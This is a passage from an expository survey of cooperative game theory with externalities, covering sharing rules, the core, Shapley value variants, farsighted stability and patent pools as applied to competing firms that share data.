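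The result for customers who always choose the most accurate firm also fails if firms can make side payments. In the earlier example with 12 identical firms, one of the five without customers could offer to replace a member of the winning seven for less than a seventh of the revenue. The six remaining members could divide the difference, so all seven firms in the new coalition would gain. The replaced firm could then make the same kind of offer.

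An equal-division rule would prevent this, because the newcomer would have to receive a full seventh and so couldn't offer the six anything extra. Without side payments, customers already enforce equal division, since firms that tie for the highest accuracy get equal market shares. Tang and colleagues' contrast between the two kinds of customer therefore holds only if firms can't pay each other. If they can, both markets need a rule against unequal deals.

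### Could firms enforce equal division?

One reply is that firms can sign enforceable contracts. Suppose A and B agree that if either leaves, it must pay the other firm half the market's total revenue. A and C could together earn all the market's revenue, but they would have only half left after paying B. A already earns at least that much, so C cannot tempt A away.

However, like the penalties Coase proposed for the factories and the laundry, such a contract can protect an unequal division as well as an equal one, and it has no effect until the firms sign it. Contracts solve the problem of enforcing an agreement but not the problem of forming one. Ray and Vohra distinguish between the two, and their survey assumes the first is solved in order to study the second.

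However, bargaining may lead to equal division without a rule that requires it. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *Endogenous Coalition Structures*, studied players who make proposals in turn and can sign permanent agreements in games with externalities. If the player who rejects a proposal makes the next one, and delay reduces payoffs only slightly, nobody will accept much less than they could get as the proposer. Identical players who reach agreement therefore receive nearly equal shares. Deriving equal division this way is better than assuming it, but the result still relies on permanent agreements, which prevent a firm left out of the first coalition from returning with a better offer.

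Another defence is that some forms of cooperation make unequal deals impractical. Bloch concedes in the 1996 paper that a fixed sharing rule is "very restrictive", but says that one arises naturally when firms share a common resource and then compete separately. If firms cooperate by training a shared model, an excluded firm can propose only another full partnership, as in Tsoy and Konstantinov's market.

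Firms that share a model could still pay each other, and they would earn equal revenue only if they were alike in other respects. A firm with a stronger brand would attract more customers with the same model. Equal division would require it to give part of that revenue to its partners, and it might earn more by staying out of the coalition.

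## The case for paying members by outside option or contribution

A sharing rule can keep a firm with a strong brand in the coalition by paying each member at least what it would earn by leaving. Alternatively, a rule can pay members according to how much they add to the coalition.

### What each member could earn outside

Economists who study cartels often use a weaker test of stability than the core. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues introduced it in 1983, in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, for a cartel that sets the market price while other firms sell as much as they like at that price. The test has two parts:

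- A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving alone while the others stay together.
- A coalition is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining it.

D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that in any market with a finite number of identical firms, at least one cartel passes both parts of the test, although the firms outside it get a disproportionate share of the benefits. The test covers only moves by one firm at a time, whereas the core also allows groups to leave.

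Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi (2012), in *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules*, built a sharing rule around this test. A member's outside option, *o*ᵢ, is what it would earn by leaving alone. The coalition S pays every member its outside option and divides the surplus in proportions λᵢ, which are fixed in advance and add up to 1:

payoff of member *i* = *o*ᵢ + λᵢ × (worth of S − sum of its members' outside options)

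If the worth of S is at least the sum of its members' outside options, no member gains by leaving alone under this rule. If the worth is less than that sum, no division can keep every member. The rule therefore makes a coalition internally stable whenever any rule could.

In the earlier pollution example, three countries have a total net benefit of 108 if they all cooperate. A or B would get 21 by leaving alone, and C would get 48. These outside options add up to 90, which leaves a surplus of 18. If the countries split the surplus equally, A and B receive 27 each and C receives 54. Under Chander and Tulkens' transfers, A and B receive 20 each.

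### A stable coalition always exists

Eyckmans and colleagues assume that at most one coalition forms and everyone else acts alone. Under their rule, at least one such grouping always passes both parts of the test. The proof starts with everyone separate, so nobody has a coalition to leave. If an outsider would gain by joining, the enlarged coalition must have a surplus, because the newcomer receives its outside option plus a share of that surplus. The enlarged coalition is therefore internally stable. This step repeats until no outsider wants to join, at the latest when the coalition includes everyone.

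A second theorem states that, with positive externalities, the coalition with the highest total payoff for members and outsiders together is stable, among all coalitions that can cover their members' outside options. Suppose an outsider would gain by joining this coalition. The enlarged coalition would then have a surplus and could also cover its members' outside options. If a merger never reduces the joint payoff of those who merge, the total payoff would be at least as high as before, because the remaining outsiders benefit too. This contradicts the choice of the original coalition if ties are broken in favour of the largest one.

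The theorem can fail without the condition on mergers, which Eyckmans and colleagues omit. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 100 as a pair, while all three players together earn only 50. A lone player earns 1 beside a pair and nothing if everyone is separate. If all three join, each first receives the 1 it could earn by leaving, and they split the remaining 47 equally. Player 3 would therefore join the pair, and the total would fall from 101 to 50.

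Their four-player example meets the condition. All four players could earn 17⅔ together, but their outside options add up to 18⅔, so the grand coalition cannot last. The best coalition that can cover its members' outside options consists of *a*, *b* and *c*, and total payoffs are then 13⅓. The rule makes this coalition stable, as the theorem guarantees, but it also makes the pair of *a* and *d* stable, so players may settle on a total of only 5⅓.

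To justify splitting the surplus equally, Eyckmans and colleagues appeal to three axioms:

- **Coalitional efficiency:** the members receive the coalition's entire worth.
- **Additivity:** payoffs in the sum of two games are the sums of the payoffs in each.
- **Anonymity:** payoffs do not depend on the players' names.

The three axioms are compatible with the proposed rule but do not single it out, because dividing each coalition's worth equally, regardless of outside options, also satisfies them. This contradicts the paper's claim that no other rule satisfies all three.

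### Too strict for cartels, too lenient for data sharing

The three-firm Cournot cartel fails this test because its members' outside options add up to 3/9 and its profit is only 1/4, which is also why its delta-core is empty. A pair fails too, because its members would earn more separately.

No cartel passes in a larger market of identical firms either. If *m* competitors remain, counting the cartel as one, the cartel earns 1/(*m* + 1)² and a departing member would earn 1/(*m* + 2)². A cartel of *k* firms therefore needs:

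[(*m* + 2)/(*m* + 1)]² ≥ *k*

The left-hand side is 9/4 if the cartel includes every firm, and at most 16/9 if it leaves any out. Only a two-firm cartel with no outsiders satisfies this condition. For three or more firms, the existence theorem guarantees no outcome better than every firm acting alone.

The data market of Tang and colleagues gives the opposite result. When customers respond gradually, a firm that stops sharing data while the other two continue has no customers. Each firm's outside option is therefore zero, and the whole market counts as surplus. Full exchange is internally stable whether each firm gets a third of the market or one gets 98% and the others 1% each. But any two firms could leave full exchange together and take half the market each.

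Eyckmans and colleagues also have a theorem for negative externalities. If mergers never reduce the merging players' joint payoff and full cooperation produces the highest total, the grand coalition is the only stable one. This result holds in the three-firm data market only because outsiders can join without the members' consent. If A and B have half the market each, C gains by joining them, but A and B would refuse C if they could because they would drop to a third each.

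The rule is more realistic if it also accounts for larger groups' threats to leave. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (2025), which Debraj Ray co-wrote, uses a solution that maximises the product of members' gains over their individual outside options while giving groups enough to deter them from leaving. In games with externalities, each coalition divides its worth this way while competing with the others. The solution cannot help the three data-pooling firms that earn 105 together, because their core is empty.

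### Contracts that preserve market shares

Another kind of agreement compares each firm's profit with what it earned before anyone shared data. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) models a firm's profit as its market share times its precision, the chance that a visiting customer buys. Better predictions therefore increase total sales and also move customers between firms.

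Colin-Mourre and colleagues prefer a contract that gives the firm with the most data everyone else's data. Each of the other firms receives just enough data to raise its precision by the same percentage as the largest firm's. If the largest firm's precision rises from 0.60 to 0.75, a firm that started at 0.48 receives enough data to reach 0.60. The ratio of their market shares stays the same, and both firms' profits rise by the same percentage. The researchers proved that no other exchange could make one firm better off without making another worse off, and that firms cannot gain by understating how much data they have.

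These results do not show whether a group would leave. Suppose three identical firms each have a precision of 0.60 alone, 0.70 with one partner's data and 0.75 with everyone's. Under the contract, they share all their data, and each gets a third of the market and a profit of 0.250. If market shares are proportional to precision, two firms that leave together earn 0.245 each, so they stay. If market shares are proportional to the square of precision, the pair earns 0.256 each and leaves. The contract's stability therefore depends on how sensitive customers are to precision, even though its terms are the same in both cases.

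### Paying for contributions

The best-known way to pay by contribution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. The players join one at a time and each receives what they add to the coalition's worth. The Shapley value is the average of these amounts over every possible order. If *s* is the number of players in a coalition S and *n* is the total number of players, player *i* receives:

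sum over every S containing *i* of [(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [v(S) − v(S without *i*)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which *i* completes S. Without externalities, this rule is the only one that is efficient, anonymous and additive and gives nothing to a player who never adds anything.

With externalities, a player's contribution depends on how the others group themselves. Suppose firms A and B have strong brands and each always earns 30 alone. Firm C earns 30 alone if A and B stay separate, but only 18 if they pool their data. Any pair earns 76, and all three together earn 120.

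C joins first, second and last equally often across the possible orders. If C joins second it adds 76 − 30 = 46, and if it joins last it adds 120 − 76 = 44. But if C joins first, its contribution could be either 30 or 18, because the procedure doesn't specify whether A and B have pooled their data. C's average contribution is 40 if we use 30 and 36 if we use 18, in which case A and B get 42 each.

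Theorists have resolved this ambiguity in several ways, which give the following payoffs:

| Version of the Shapley value | C's worth alone | A and B receive | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Clippel and Serrano | 30 (outsiders separate) | 40 each | 40 |
| Macho-Stadler and colleagues | 24 (average) | 41 each | 38 |
| McQuillin | 18 (outsiders united) | 42 each | 36 |
| Myerson | 6 (in effect) | 44 each | 32 |

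Roger Myerson's 1977 version is the oldest. With three players, it has the same effect as subtracting C's loss of 12 twice. In 2007, Inés Macho-Stadler, David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein proposed averaging over the possible groupings. Ben McQuillin's version followed in 2009.

De Clippel and Serrano (2007), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, justify the first row by dividing a player's move from one coalition to another into two steps. The player first leaves and stands alone, so the old coalition loses the player's own contribution. The player then joins another coalition, which may affect the old one again through an externality. Their "externality-free" value is the only efficient and anonymous rule under which payoffs depend only on the first kind of loss.

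They allow externalities to affect pay, and calculate how far payoffs can move if a player whose contributions all rise never receives less. In this example, C must receive between 36 and 40, and A and B between 40 and 42 each. Myerson's version falls outside these limits.

The differences can be larger with more players. In one of de Clippel and Serrano's examples, player 1 earns 1 if all 100 others stay separate, and nothing if any of them cooperate. All 101 players together also earn 1. The externality-free value gives 2/101 to player 1, about twice as much as to anyone else. Macho-Stadler and colleagues' version gives almost exactly equal shares, because complete separation is one of a vast number of groupings and has very little weight in the average.

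### A fair division may be unstable

The Shapley value can lie outside the core even when there are no externalities and the core is not empty. In Dehez and Pacini's example, the Shapley value divides 97 into 31, 24.5 and 41.5. This division is only just in the core, because the second and third players together get exactly the 66 they could earn as a pair.

If the total falls to 94, each player's Shapley value falls by 1. The second and third players then receive 64 together and would do better to leave. Payoffs of 27, 21 and 46 would keep everyone in the coalition. The Shapley value does not give these payoffs because it averages contributions across all coalitions, while a stable division must give each coalition at least what it could get by leaving.

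In a convex game without externalities, paying each player what they add to the coalition when they join gives a division in the core, whatever order the players join in. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all orders, so it is in the core too.

Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues (2021), in *On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities*, extended this result using a stronger condition than Hafalir's convexity, which also requires that contributions not decrease when outsiders are divided into smaller groups. They proved that only games with negative or no externalities can meet this condition, and that in games that meet it, the externality-free value is in the core under any assumption about how outsiders respond. Harm to outsiders is therefore compatible with paying members by contribution, provided that cooperation becomes more productive as the coalition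 grows.

This condition is hard for the data-sharing firms to meet. In both the example with C's weaker brand and the earlier one with identical firms, the three would have to earn at least 122 together. In the three-firm version of Tang and colleagues' market, the third firm adds nothing, because two already have all the customers.

### Will everyone negotiate together?

The Shapley value assumes that the grand coalition has formed and only its worth remains to be divided. Maskin (2016), in *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, objects that externalities can prevent it from forming. In Maskin's bargaining game, the players arrive one at a time and try to recruit each other. In the earlier example, the first player does better by staying out than by recruiting the other two. Maskin reports that all six orders of arrival lead to a pair and an outsider.

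Harmful externalities change the calculation. Suppose A, B and C are the identical data-pooling firms that earn 105 together, 76 as a pair and 20 as the outsider. If B turns down A's offer, the two compete for C. Each is willing to pay up to 56, the difference between earning 76 with C and 20 without it. The winner pays 56 and keeps 20, so B gets 20 whether it wins or loses. A can therefore recruit B for 20, then C for another 20, and keep 65.

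The grand coalition forms even though the core is empty. B and C receive 40 between them, although they could earn 76 as a pair. Each firm accepts poor terms from A for fear of being excluded, and the contracts are binding, so B and C cannot later leave to form the pair.

In 2003, Maskin stated that the grand coalition always forms in this bargaining game if externalities are negative or absent, but he proved it only for three players. *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* (De Clippel and Serrano, 2008) gives a counterexample with four. All four players could earn 120 together, but *a* and *d* form one pair and *b* and *c* another, for a total of 110. Player *b* can get 100 by refusing *a*'s offer, so *a* would have to pay *b* at least that much. Player *c* would then demand 29, which *c* could earn by recruiting *d*. These payments would total at least 129, so *a* prefers to pair with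 *d* and get 9. The example has no externalities, but the same problem arises if the numbers are changed slightly to introduce negative externalities.

De Clippel and Serrano nevertheless support Maskin's broader point that externalities can prevent full cooperation. In their alternative model, players first choose whom to negotiate with and then divide each coalition's worth by a version of the Shapley value. In Maskin's example, the three players would receive 7.5, 8 and 8.5 in the grand coalition, but any of them could earn 9 by staying out while the other two cooperate. If outsiders earned nothing, all three would prefer the grand coalition.

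The sharing rule itself can also prevent full cooperation. In another of their examples, a player alone earns nothing, the pairs earn 16, 14 and 12, and all three players earn 18. The Shapley value gives the players 7, 6 and 5 in the grand coalition, but the first two would get 8 each as a pair, so they exclude the third. The third player would offer one of them more than 8 to form a pair, but the rule does not allow it.

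Whether departing firms have to follow the rule also matters in the example with C's weaker brand. The table shows how much the three firms must earn together for the grand coalition to be stable under each version of the Shapley value:

| Version of the Shapley value | Total needed if departing firms can divide freely | Total needed if they must use the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| De Clippel and Serrano | 114 | 114 |
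| Macho-Stadler and colleagues | 115.5 | 111 |
| McQuillin | 117 | 108 |
| Myerson | 120 | 102 |

Paying C less makes it easier for C to tempt A or B away with a better offer. But if departing firms must use the same rule, each member of a pair gets 38. Every pair includes A or B, so the grand coalition is stable as long as those two receive at least 38 each. A rule that pays C less can therefore stabilise the grand coalition even when the core is empty.

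Eyckmans and colleagues' rule with equal shares of the surplus gives the same payoffs as Myerson's version here. If the three firms earn 105, A and B receive 39 each and C receives 27. A and B would get less in any pair, and C would get only 18 if it left and they pooled their data. Three identical firms with the same total could not achieve this, because any rule that treated them alike would give each 35. The agreement still depends on the rule binding firms that leave. Otherwise C could offer A 40 of the 76 they would earn as a pair and keep 36.

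## The view that the core is the wrong test among competitors

An agreement is outside the core if some group could gain by leaving it. Critics reply that a possible gain is not enough to rule an agreement out, because the gain may depend on the group refusing profitable deals with everyone else. If the group's members would soon go back to trading with the firms they left, their threat to leave is not credible.

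### A departure that might not last

Yang and Kandasamy (2026), in *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities*, make this argument about goods that firms can copy, such as datasets or software. In their model, firms swap copies one for one, without money. Each firm benefits from the goods it holds and suffers from the goods its rivals hold:

payoff of firm *i* = *x*ᵢ − sum over all other firms *j* of (βᵢⱼ × *x*ⱼ)

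Here *x*ᵢ is the number of goods firm *i* holds, and βᵢⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely firms *i* and *j* compete. A swap gives each partner 1 − βᵢⱼ, which is always positive, but it hurts every other firm.

In their example, four firms each start with one good that nobody else has, and β is 0.9 for every pair. Each swap therefore raises each partner's payoff by 0.1 and lowers the payoff of every other firm by 1.8. The table shows one possible sequence of swaps.

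| Swaps made | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Only A with B | −1.6 | −1.6 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| A, B and C with one another | −3.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 | −7.1 |
| Then A with D | −3.2 | −5.1 | −5.1 | −7.0 |
| Then B with D | −5.0 | −5.0 | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| Then C with D, so everyone has everything | −6.8 | −6.8 | −6.8 | −6.8 |

If all four firms share everything, each gets 4 − 0.9 × 12 = −6.8. A, B and C could get −3.3 each by sharing only with one another, so full exchange is not in the core. Yang and Kandasamy object that the three gain only because there is less sharing overall. The three also would have no reason to stay loyal to their group. A and B would do better without C, and once the three have left, A can gain by going back to trade with D. If B and C do the same, each of the four firms gets −6.8 again.

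Which outcomes are in the core here depends on how a group that breaks away expects the other firms to respond. Suppose the firms agree to share nothing. Under worst-case expectations, a pair that breaks the agreement expects the other two to swap as well, which would leave every firm with −3.4. The members of a larger group cannot all gain either, because each swap lowers their combined payoff. Sharing nothing is therefore core-stable. If a pair instead expects the other two to do nothing, each of its members expects to get −1.6. No outcome gives three of the four firms that much, so some pair would always break away and the core is empty.

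### Stability one swap at a time

Yang and Kandasamy instead propose testing whether an outcome is pairwise stable, meaning that no two firms can both gain from another swap. Firms may swap only goods they owned at the start, since data-sharing and licensing agreements usually forbid members from passing on what they receive. In the four-firm example, every swap benefits both partners, so full exchange is the only pairwise-stable outcome.

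Yang and Kandasamy also change the test of whether a firm should take part. They compare its payoff from taking part with its payoff from staying out while the others trade. The usual standard is that no firm should end up worse off than it started. Suppose A has good 1, B has good 2, and C has both. C has nothing to gain from a swap, but loses if A and B make one. Protecting C would require forbidding that swap, which A and B could then arrange privately.

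Their protocol, CLEAR, has a planner propose swaps in rounds, which firms accept or reject. It is designed to remove two reasons for rejecting a proposal:

- **A less threatening partner.** A firm might turn down a close competitor in the hope of making the same swap later with a more distant one. CLEAR therefore schedules swaps between the firms that compete least before it turns to closer rivals.
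- **A rarer good.** Suppose A has goods 1 and 3, B has good 2, and C has good 1. If A gives B good 1, C has nothing left to offer B. If A gives B good 3 instead, B can also get good 1 from C. Before giving up on a pair, CLEAR checks whether rearranging earlier swaps in this way would make room for another.

Yang and Kandasamy proved that under CLEAR, accepting every proposal is a firm's best strategy if the others do the same. The outcome is then pairwise stable, and the planner needs only one round. They also proved that no firm would do better by staying out. This is less obvious because a firm's absence can prevent a close rival from trading. Suppose A and C have good 1, while B and D have good 2. If A takes part, it swaps with B, and C swaps with D. If A stays out, B may swap with C, leaving D without a partner. A then avoids the harm from D gaining good 1, but it also misses out on good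 2, which is worth more to A than avoiding that harm.

Three impossibility results explain why the guarantees are not stronger:

- No protocol can always produce a pairwise-stable outcome and also make acceptance the best strategy whatever the other firms do. A firm that knows some of the others will reject everything may gain by holding out for a better partner.
- No such protocol can always persuade firms to reveal what they own. Suppose A and B report good 1 and C reports good 2, and the planner pairs A with C. If A secretly has good 2 as well, hiding it brings A only a duplicate, but prevents B from getting good 2. If the planner would have chosen B, then B has the same incentive. CLEAR therefore assumes that the planner knows what each firm owns.
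- A protocol with only one round cannot achieve both pairwise stability and willing acceptance. If the planner offers C swaps with both A and B, C will accept only one, since both would bring it the same good. If the planner offers only one and a firm rejects it, the other profitable swap never comes up.

Yang and Kandasamy do not require efficiency. If each firm's β values add up to at least 1 and no firm starts with every good, swaps cannot make any firm better off than it was at the start without hurting another. If the values add up to less than 1, Yang and Kandasamy conjecture that no other allocation could make some firms better off than they are under CLEAR without hurting others.

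### What a test of pairs overlooks

Full exchange passes the pairwise test because no two firms have anything left to swap, but the test doesn't check whether a group would have done better by sharing less.

Tang and colleagues chose the core because an agreement that no single firm would abandon may still fail when a group can leave. In their market with 12 identical firms and linear weights, a pair that left full exchange would lose 87% of its customers if the other ten kept sharing. No group of six or fewer could gain by leaving, but a group of eight could.

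Yang and Kandasamy's objection applies to this market too. If one of the eight members of the departing group then exchanges all its data with an outsider, its market share rises from 10.3% to 11.4%, and the outsider's rises from 4.4% to 5.7%. Every member of the group has the same incentive.

But if firms think ahead, the temptation to trade with D need not bring all of them back. In the four-firm example, suppose A has already gone back to trade with D. B could gain 0.1 by doing the same, but C would then follow, and B would fall from −5.1 to −6.8. B therefore does better to stay out, and so does C. This leaves A at −3.2 and B and C at −5.1 each. All three are still better off than under full exchange, even without a contract to keep them together.

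Firms that look ahead would also stick to sharing nothing, even though that outcome fails the pairwise test. If only one possible swap remains, the two firms will make it. If two remain, no pair will go first, because the other swap would follow and at least one of the pair would lose 1.8. If three remain, a pair can safely swap, knowing that trading will then stop. The pattern continues, with a swap when an odd number remain and none when an even number remain, so nobody starts when all six are available.

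A contract could protect the departing group more fully. A gains only 0.1 by trading with D, so even a small penalty would prevent the trade. Yang and Kandasamy already assume that firms can enforce a ban on passing on other firms' data, so firms could presumably also enforce a promise not to share their own data with an outsider. The pairwise test does not allow for such a promise.

### Allowing only one coalition to form at a time

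Another alternative limits how a departing group can reorganise. In *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, players rank the possible groupings and consider only the immediate result of a move. When players leave, the partners they abandon end up alone, and coalitions that lose no members stay together. The core allows departing players to regroup into several coalitions, but in the paper's "stable set" a departure counts only if they form a single one. This rules out some departures, so the stable set always includes the core and may be larger.

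The difference matters in an example with six players, in which players 1, 3 and 5 can each pair with 2, 4 or 6. Suppose the pairs are 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. Players 3, 4, 5 and 6 would all prefer the pairs 3–6 and 4–5, but they gain only if both new pairs form together. If only 3 and 6 pair up, 4 and 5 are left alone, and 3 and 6 like that less than the original grouping. The original grouping is therefore in the stable set but not in the core. No grouping in this example is in the core, while four are in the stable set.

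One of those four consists of the pairs 1–4, 2–3 and 5–6, although all six players would prefer 1–2, 3–6 and 4–5. Players who could agree to switch together would have little reason to keep the worse arrangement. The stable set is more convincing for firms that negotiate separately and cannot coordinate several deals at once. It does not guarantee stability either, because it is empty in the paper's three-player example, where another pair can always displace the one that forms.

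### Looking several moves ahead

Ray and Vohra criticise the core for testing an agreement against departures without testing whether those departures would last. A firm that left the three-firm cartel, for example, would gain only until the other two separated, which they would have reason to do, so a firm that foresees this will stay.

Their "farsighted core" builds this reasoning into the definition. In the basic version, coalitions can split but not merge. Complete separation is stable because nobody can split further. The definition then works back to larger coalitions. A grouping is unstable if a chain of splits leads from it to a stable grouping, and every group that moves prefers that stable grouping to the one in place when it moved. Without externalities, this test gives the same outcomes as the ordinary core if any part of a coalition is free to break away. Looking ahead matters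 when later moves by others can change what the departing group earns.

Equilibrium binding agreements, which Ray and Vohra introduced in 1997, use a related test. A departing group may need others to split off too before it reaches the outcome it wants. It can count on this only if, whenever some of the others go back to their old partners, at least one of those who returned would still prefer to split off.

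This reasoning does not stabilise the agreement among the three data-pooling firms. Suppose each coalition divides its earnings equally. If A and B leave C, each earns 38 instead of 35. Neither then wants to break up the pair, since separate firms earn only 30 each, so their departure is credible. Breaking up the remaining pair is profitable in the cartel because the departing firm can sell more, but a firm that left the pair in the data market would lose the advantage it had formed the pair to get.

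Departures that hurt outsiders can still lack credibility in other settings. Ray and Vohra describe a political model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which three players have power of 4, 5 and 6 and share the benefits of office in proportion to it. Members with more than half of a ruling group's power can expel the rest, who then get nothing. The players with 4 and 5 could expel the player with 6 and both gain at first, but the player with 5 could then expel the player with 4. The weaker member of any pair could be expelled in the same way, so no pair expels the third player, and all three remain in office even though their arrangement is not in the core.

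Foresight is hard to define when play could continue in several ways. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, player 1 can keep a payoff of 1 or let player 2 choose between two outcomes. One pays 10 to each player, and the other pays 20 to player 2 and nothing to player 1. Under a standard definition of farsighted stability, player 1 can count on the 10, although player 2 would choose the 20. A more cautious definition, which Michael Chwe proposed in 1994, avoids this mistake. But if player 2's payoffs are swapped, player 1 fears an outcome under the cautious definition that player 2 would never choose. Ray and Vohra therefore favour specifying who can move at each stage and working out what they would do, instead of assuming that players are optimistic or pessimistic.

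### Which agreements can firms change?

Whether a departure is credible depends partly on how long agreements last and who can change them. Ray and Vohra treat both as basic features of any model of coalitions. Suppose A and B have left C and now earn 38 each, while C earns 20. The three could still earn 105 together and divide it however they like.

| Agreement between A and B | What C can do | Result |
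|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Nothing | A and B keep 38 each, C keeps 20 |
| Open to change if both consent | Offer both of them a better deal | For example, A and B get 39 each, C gets 27 |
| Temporary | Tempt one of them away when it expires | No division is safe |

If the agreement between A and B is permanent, their departure is final. If they can change the agreement only by mutual consent, C can't tempt A away from B, but it can persuade both to let it join. The three firms can then cooperate even though the core is empty, provided that A and B need C's consent to leave again. As with the factories and the laundry, the firms that sign first get better terms. Ray and Vohra find a similar advantage in a model of public goods, where a player who commits to staying out may receive a generous offer to return.

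If agreements expire, the cycle of competing offers can restart each time one does. The core describes this situation well, since it assumes that any group is free to leave. An offer to bring C back may also fail, because C has little reason to accept terms that A and B can abandon next period.

Firms must also be able to detect a breach. If A can secretly share data with D, a penalty for doing so gives B and C little protection, and Yang and Kandasamy's objection largely holds again.

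The type of data also matters. Firms can't take back copies of a finished dataset, so A, B and C cannot move from −6.8 to −3.3 by leaving after a full exchange. They would have to break away before sharing. Once they have shared, the only possible changes are further swaps, which the pairwise test covers. But firms that supply one another with new customer records every week can stop at any time, and old records may soon lose their value. A group can then leave an existing exchange and deprive outsiders of something they still need, as the core assumes.

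## Evidence from experiments, patent pools and technology alliances

Economists have studied whether breakaway groups last, and how everyone else reacts, in laboratory games and in patent pools, in which companies license their patents jointly. Nearly all of this evidence concerns positive externalities, so it may not apply to firms that lose customers when others cooperate without them.

### Coalitions in the laboratory

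Experiments on coalitions often use a public-goods game. Suppose five players have 10 tokens each, and every token a player contributes pays 0.4 tokens to each of the five. A player acting alone gets back only 0.4 of each token and so contributes nothing. A coalition that maximises its joint earnings will contribute if it has at least three members, since each token then returns at least 1.2 tokens to them.

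| Coalition size | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 | 26 |
| 5 | 20 | none outside |

The standard theory predicts a coalition of three. A fourth player would earn 16 by joining but earns 22 by staying out. If one of the three left, the other two would stop contributing, because they would earn only 8 each if they continued. The player who left would then earn 10 instead of 12. The coalition is stable only because the remaining members would stop cooperating if one left, as the gamma assumption also predicts.

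Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, compared several kinds of coalition with a game in which players contributed individually. When members had to take full account of their benefits to one another, only a few players joined, as the theory predicts. But players may also have stayed out just to keep their tokens, without working out what the others would do.

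*Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* reports another experiment, in which coalitions were larger when the public good was more valuable. The theory predicts smaller ones, because fewer members are then needed to make contributing worthwhile. If each contributed token paid 0.6 to everyone instead of 0.4, for example, two members would be enough. The larger coalitions are more reason to doubt that players reason as the theory assumes. Players also contributed more when they could form a coalition than when they could not.

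These experiments provide little evidence about the data market, where the incentives to join are reversed. In the table, an outsider earns 10 more than a member, so people must be persuaded to join. Among firms competing for customers, outsiders want to join, and members may want to keep them out. An experiment in which few people volunteer for a coalition does not show whether those excluded from one would unite against it or manage to lure away one of its members.

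A 2010 laboratory experiment by Rudy Santore, Michael McKee and David Bjornstad tested the benefits of patent pools more than patent holders' willingness to join them. Its abstract is included in *Patent Pool Literature Review*, an online bibliography. A manufacturer needed licences from several patent holders, who could charge fixed fees, royalties on each sale, or both. Royalties raise the price of the product and reduce sales. Fixed fees avoid this but are hard to coordinate. For example, if the manufacturer can afford 100 in total and two patent holders ask for 55 each, it buys neither licence and everyone loses. Santore and colleagues found that setting prices as a pool could reduce such failures.

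### Why a patent holder may stay out

Modern technical standards often rely on patents from dozens of companies. A manufacturer needs a licence for every essential patent, meaning one its product must use to meet the standard. If each owner sets its own royalty, the total can be so high that few manufacturers buy licences. A patent pool offers one licence at one price and divides the revenue among its members.

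*Coalition formation for a consortium standard through a standard body and a patent pool* (Aoki and Nagaoka, 2005) models this with the same equations as the Cournot market described earlier, with each owner's royalty replacing a firm's output and the number of licences sold replacing the price. Five separate owners charge a total of 0.83 and earn 0.028 each. If they pool their patents, they charge 0.50 and earn 0.25 together. The pool sells three times as many licences as the separate owners do and, unlike the Cournot cartel, benefits its customers as well as its members.

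The externality is positive. If four of the five form a pool, the fifth raises its royalty from 0.17 to 0.33, and its revenue rises from 0.028 to 0.111. It then earns as much as the other four combined.

Aoki and Nagaoka used Maskin's bargaining game, in which players arrive one at a time, to see whether all patent owners would join a pool. With three owners, all of them join. If the first owner stays out, the other two earn 0.111 between them as a pair and 0.125 between them separately, so they don't form a pool. The first owner would then earn only 0.063, and it can do better by recruiting the others. The three end up with 0.076, 0.063 and 0.111, in order of arrival.

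With five owners, the first stays out and gets 0.111. The other four earn the same in total whether or not they pool, and Aoki and Nagaoka assume that they do so because of a small additional advantage. To form a pool of all five, the first owner would have to pay the second 0.111 and the other three 0.028 each, leaving itself 0.056. Aoki and Nagaoka conclude that outsiders are inevitable when there are many patent owners, because the rest will still want a pool if one owner stays out.

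### What happened when some firms stayed out

Aoki and Nagaoka compared their model with three technologies: MPEG-2, a standard for compressing video; DVD players and discs; and W-CDMA, a standard for third-generation mobile phones. The DVD companies formed two pools, known as 3C and 6C. The table shows the situation around the time of their 2005 paper.

| Pool | Members | Important outsiders | Division of royalties |
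|---|---|---|---|
| MPEG-2 | 23 organisations | IBM, Lucent | By number of patents |
| DVD, 3C | Sony, Philips, Pioneer | 6C, Thomson | Not by number of patents |
| DVD, 6C | Hitachi, Matsushita, Mitsubishi Electric, Time Warner, Toshiba, Victor Company of Japan | 3C, Thomson | By number of patents |
| W-CDMA | 7 firms committed | Qualcomm, Motorola, Ericsson, Nokia | By number of patents, up to a cap |

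The MPEG-2 pool kept going without IBM and Lucent and attracted new members after it began licensing in 1997. By 2004 it had 734 licensees, and an industry expert told Aoki and Nagaoka that it covered more than 90% of the essential patents. Their model would not predict such broad membership with so many patent holders.

They attribute its success to benefits that only members receive. The pool spares members the expense of negotiating separately with 734 manufacturers. It also pays an independent expert to verify that each patent is essential, which helps members collect royalties. The model leaves out most of these savings. Mattioli (2018), in *Patent Pool Outsiders*, cites an earlier estimate he made with Robert Merges that a pool for a popular video or audio standard saves the electronics industry $400 million to $600 million.

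The DVD companies, by contrast, split into separate pools when one of them stayed out. Ten firms agreed on the standard in December 1995 and at first planned a single licence. After Thomson decided to license its patents separately, Sony, Philips and Pioneer formed the 3C pool, and the other six formed 6C. A manufacturer needed licences from both pools and from Thomson.

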